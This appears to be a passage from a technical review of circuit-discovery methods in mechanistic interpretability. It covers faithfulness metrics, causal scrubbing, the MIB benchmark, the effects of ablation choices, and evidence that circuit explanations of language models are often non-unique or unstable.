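ΔW = W_specialised − W_base = sum over k of σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

Taking the SVD of the weight change is most convenient after LoRA fine-tuning. A rank-8 update, for example, has at most eight terms per matrix, whereas full fine-tuning can change every direction. The terms show what training changed, but the largest ones may have little effect on a given prediction, as with any SVD. Cao and colleagues suggest comparing models through learned components of their weights instead, but they have not yet tried it.

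## Testing whether a circuit explanation holds

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. A good score shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour under the chosen ablation, but several different circuits in the same model can score equally well.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let m be the metric, usually the logit difference. Write m(model) for the full model, m(circuit) for the circuit with everything else ablated, and m(empty) for the model with everything ablated. One common definition is

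faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)].

If these values are 3.5, 2.9 and 0.5, faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer may favour that answer more strongly than the full model does.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike after the same components are removed from both. Wang and colleagues tested completeness on their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets of heads to remove, so in practice researchers sample them or search for the sets whose removal makes the circuit and model differ most.

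A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. For every component v, there should be some set K of other components in the circuit for which

|m(circuit without K) − m(circuit without K and v)|

is large. This does not require the circuit to be the smallest faithful one. A backup head that matters only when the main heads are missing still passes, because K can contain the main heads.

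### Causal scrubbing and statistical tests

Measuring faithfulness checks which components matter, but not what they do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks both. The researcher hypothesizes what information each component carries, then replaces the component's value with its value on another prompt where that information is the same. Everything irrelevant under the hypothesis gets values from random prompts. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should preserve the model's performance.

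If the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry only the position of the repeated name, swapping their output between any two prompts with the same order of names should leave the logit difference unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that the output also identifies the name itself, so swapping it between prompts with different names would probably lower the logit difference, which would be evidence that the heads carry more than position.

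Vague hypotheses pass this test more easily because they allow fewer swaps. For example, the hypothesis that every component uses the whole prompt allows none, so it always gets a perfect score.

Shi and colleagues (2024) turned the usual criteria into statistical hypothesis tests. One tests whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often. Another tests whether the model's output is still related to the original output after the circuit is removed. A third tests whether removing each of the circuit's edges does more damage than removing a randomly added edge. They also compared circuits with random ones of the same size. Of six circuits from earlier work, those built by hand met the criteria well, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

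### A shared benchmark

Comparisons between discovery methods used to depend on each paper's own tasks and metrics. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model represents a particular variable. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

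In the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upward. Plotting faithfulness f against the proportion of edges k gives a curve, from which Mueller and colleagues compute two scores:

CPR = area under f(k),

CMD = area between f(k) and 1.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely a circuit matches the model, with lower values indicating a closer match. A circuit with faithfulness 1.3 therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD.

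The table shows some of the CMD results. Its last column gives the scores on a model with a known circuit, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
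| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG averages gradients between the corrupted and clean runs, and the version that blends prompts did best overall. Exact patching did very well on GPT-2 but poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples and because testing edges separately doesn't predict the effect of removing many at once. Methods that searched with corrupted prompts had an advantage because the benchmark also uses them for ablation.

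The CPR and CMD results must come from different circuits. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20, so the circuits behind that result average about three times the model's logit difference. Its CMD of 0.04 requires circuits that closely match the model. The same scores can produce both kinds of circuit, depending on which edges the researcher keeps.

#### Calibration on a known circuit

In most models, nobody knows the true circuit, so Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve IOI through a circuit they had specified in advance. They then measured how well each method's scores separated the edges in that circuit from all the others.

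The results only partly agree with CMD. Information flow routes, which connect components with similar outputs and inputs without any intervention, identified the known edges as well as the leading version of EAP-IG did, but the circuits they found matched the other models poorly. EAP with mean ablation also did better on the known circuit than its CMD would suggest. A high faithfulness score is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a method finds the right edges. However, this test used a single model with an artificial circuit, and a naturally trained model may spread its computation more widely.

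#### Finding variables instead of circuits

The benchmark's other track tests claims about what an activation represents. For example, a researcher might claim that a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the units column. In that algorithm, replacing the 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 changes the answer from 42 to 32. The test makes the same swap inside the language model, on the features that supposedly hold the carried digit, and counts how often the model gives the algorithm's answer.

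Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction for each variable, did best overall. For the answer to multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, it scored 95% averaged over layers. Selecting individual neurons scored 84%, and selecting sparse autoencoder features scored 73%. For the carried digit in addition, none of these methods averaged more than 33% in the same model. They may have missed the variable, or the model may add without using a carried digit.

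#### Later entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team recomputed EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts, discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign, and changed how it selected edges. This combination gave the best or nearly the best CMD on several tasks, but it did worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

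No entry had the best score on every metric and task, and many left out the larger models. Some improvements are tiny, such as a CMD of 0.02 instead of 0.03.

In the variable track, non-linear versions of DAS raised the average score for locating a city's country in Llama-3.1-8B from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible non-linear methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain. But a simpler, less flexible version did equally well on this task, so the extra flexibility alone doesn't explain the gain.

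### The choice of ablation

Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that seemingly minor changes to the ablation had large effects on faithfulness scores. They concluded that the scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

The toy model with components A and B shows how this can happen. If a circuit contains only the route from A through B to the output, and the direct route gets its value from the corrupted prompt, y is 0.5. The full model gives 1 and the empty circuit gives 0, so faithfulness is 0.5.

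If we use mean ablation instead, with a dataset in which a quarter of the prompts are clean, the average of a is 0.5 and the average of b is 0.125, so the empty circuit gives 0.625. The circuit gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as the full model, so faithfulness rises to 1. The average still contains some of the information that the circuit was supposed to supply.

### Two pathways and three perfect circuits

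Even with a fixed ablation, more than one circuit may get a perfect score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this for a tiny model whose input X is 0 or 1. Two components, L and R, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Ablating a component sets it to 0, so L alone and R alone each reproduce the full model's output.

The circuits {L}, {R} and {L, R} each reproduce the model's output on both inputs, so all three are perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit discards {L, R}, the only one that includes both pathways, and still leaves a tie between {L} and {R}. No reasonable preference can break the tie, because exchanging L and R leaves the model unchanged.

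To separate the candidates, we can set one component by hand and compare what each circuit predicts with what the model does.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, L set to 1 | X = 0, R set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {L} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {R} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {L, R} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit {L} omits R, so it wrongly predicts that changing R has no effect, and {R} wrongly predicts the same for L. Only {L, R} predicts every result.

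The circuit {L, R} also meets Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, but {L} does not. If X is 1 and we remove L, the circuit {L} outputs 0 while the model still outputs 1. {L, R} meets their minimality criterion too, since each component matters once the other is removed.

This works because we know in advance which two components to change. In a large model, we may not know the redundant pathways, or they may be active only on certain prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem. Self-repair, in which other heads take over from a disabled one, suggests that such redundancy is common in language models.

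### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could test nearly every possible explanation. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

One study first searched for circuits and found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. It then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

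The researchers started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They accepted a match only if swapping those results between inputs always made the network produce the same output as the algorithm would after the same swap. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity.

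These counts are high partly because the tests are permissive. The circuit search checked only whether a circuit gives the right output, so it can accept all of {L}, {R} and {L, R}. Many of the circuits may differ only in a few unimportant connections. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because each also passed a test based on interventions. Interventions therefore rule out some explanations but don't always leave only one.

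The networks are far simpler than a language model. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but couldn't search the earlier ones. Nobody has made a comparable count in a language model.

### How much circuits vary

Another test is to run the same method on slightly different data and see how much the circuit changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) first measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When EAP estimated the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model itself, and EAP's gradient approximation adds more.

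They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
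|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generate new prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 100 edges each would have an index of 0.56 if they shared 72 edges. Resampling changes the circuit more than generating new prompts does, perhaps because drawing with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them. The rows aren't fully comparable because the subject-verb agreement task had no paraphrases. On that task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct disagreed with the model about three-quarters of the time.

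Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. For the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only 3 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both had a circuit error of about 0.2, so neither is preferable on that measure. The circuits for IOI in the same model also differed from each other, but this is less informative because they had at most 12 edges and their predictions differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts.

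Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the problem in the OR example. No amount of data would be enough to choose between {L} and {R}, but more prompts or better estimates might reduce some of the variation in EAP-IG.

### Seven analytic choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often different but defensible analyses lead to different conclusions. The study, a single-author preprint from August, covers only the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. It varies the discovery method, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording and the sample of prompts. Every option comes from published work.

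Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement gave the circuit's rough size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers.

| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |

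The most common statement, covering 41.1% of the circuits, described a large circuit in early layers. The second most common, covering 28.5%, described a small circuit in late layers. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04.

Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001, and such pairs make up 18% of all comparisons. The smallest circuits also got only about half the prompts right, roughly the same as choosing between the two names at random, so few researchers would publish one as an explanation of IOI.

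The 27.1% figure is therefore the fairest measure of disagreement about where the behaviour is located. Random circuits of the same size disagreed on 38.2% of pairs, so the discovery methods find something real. But two analysts with equally large circuits would disagree about the layers more than a quarter of the time. Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M.

### What researchers can do

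One response is that an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that works. In the OR example, {L} is enough to predict the output on normal inputs, but it would lead someone to expect, wrongly, that disabling L will stop the behaviour. When the evidence doesn't distinguish {L} from {R}, the accurate conclusion is that either pathway is enough.

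Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models solve a task in the same way, without identifying the algorithm either one uses. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, so the variants keep the same algorithm but have different internal values. They treat the two algorithms as equivalent if a model's internal values are at least as close to the other model's as to those of its own variants.

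To calibrate the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built each into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, was high for models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and fell to 0.01 between those and the two that count. On IOI, the score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. They relied on published IOI circuits to decide which parts they could change, so mistakes in those circuits could affect this result.

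Researchers can also report how uncertain a circuit is. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples of the prompts. A stable circuit can still be wrong, since a method may make the same mistake every time.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends applying the same method to networks with random weights. If one of 20 random networks scores as well as the trained one, the estimated p-value is (1 + 1)/(20 + 1), or about 0.10. The paper reports a test of this kind on classifiers that predict the sentiment of a film review from the internal values of BERT, an older language model. These classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on versions of BERT with random weights. Comparing a circuit only with guessing could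 be similarly misleading.

New prompts test whether an explanation applies beyond the examples that produced it. The *MIB* benchmark has a private test set for this, with names and objects that don't appear in its public IOI data. A harder test is to use the explanation to predict a failure. Wang and colleagues predicted that GPT-2 small would choose the wrong name if both names were repeated, and it began to do so. Unusual prompts like these can also distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary prompts equally well.

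Agreement between methods is most informative when the methods rest on different assumptions. EAP and EAP-IG both use gradients and the same corrupted prompts, so they can share errors. The reported overlap between the ACC++ and path patching circuits for IOI is stronger evidence, because ACC++ uses no corrupted prompts. But both methods trace the undamaged model, so neither is likely to find a backup pathway that becomes active only when something else fails.
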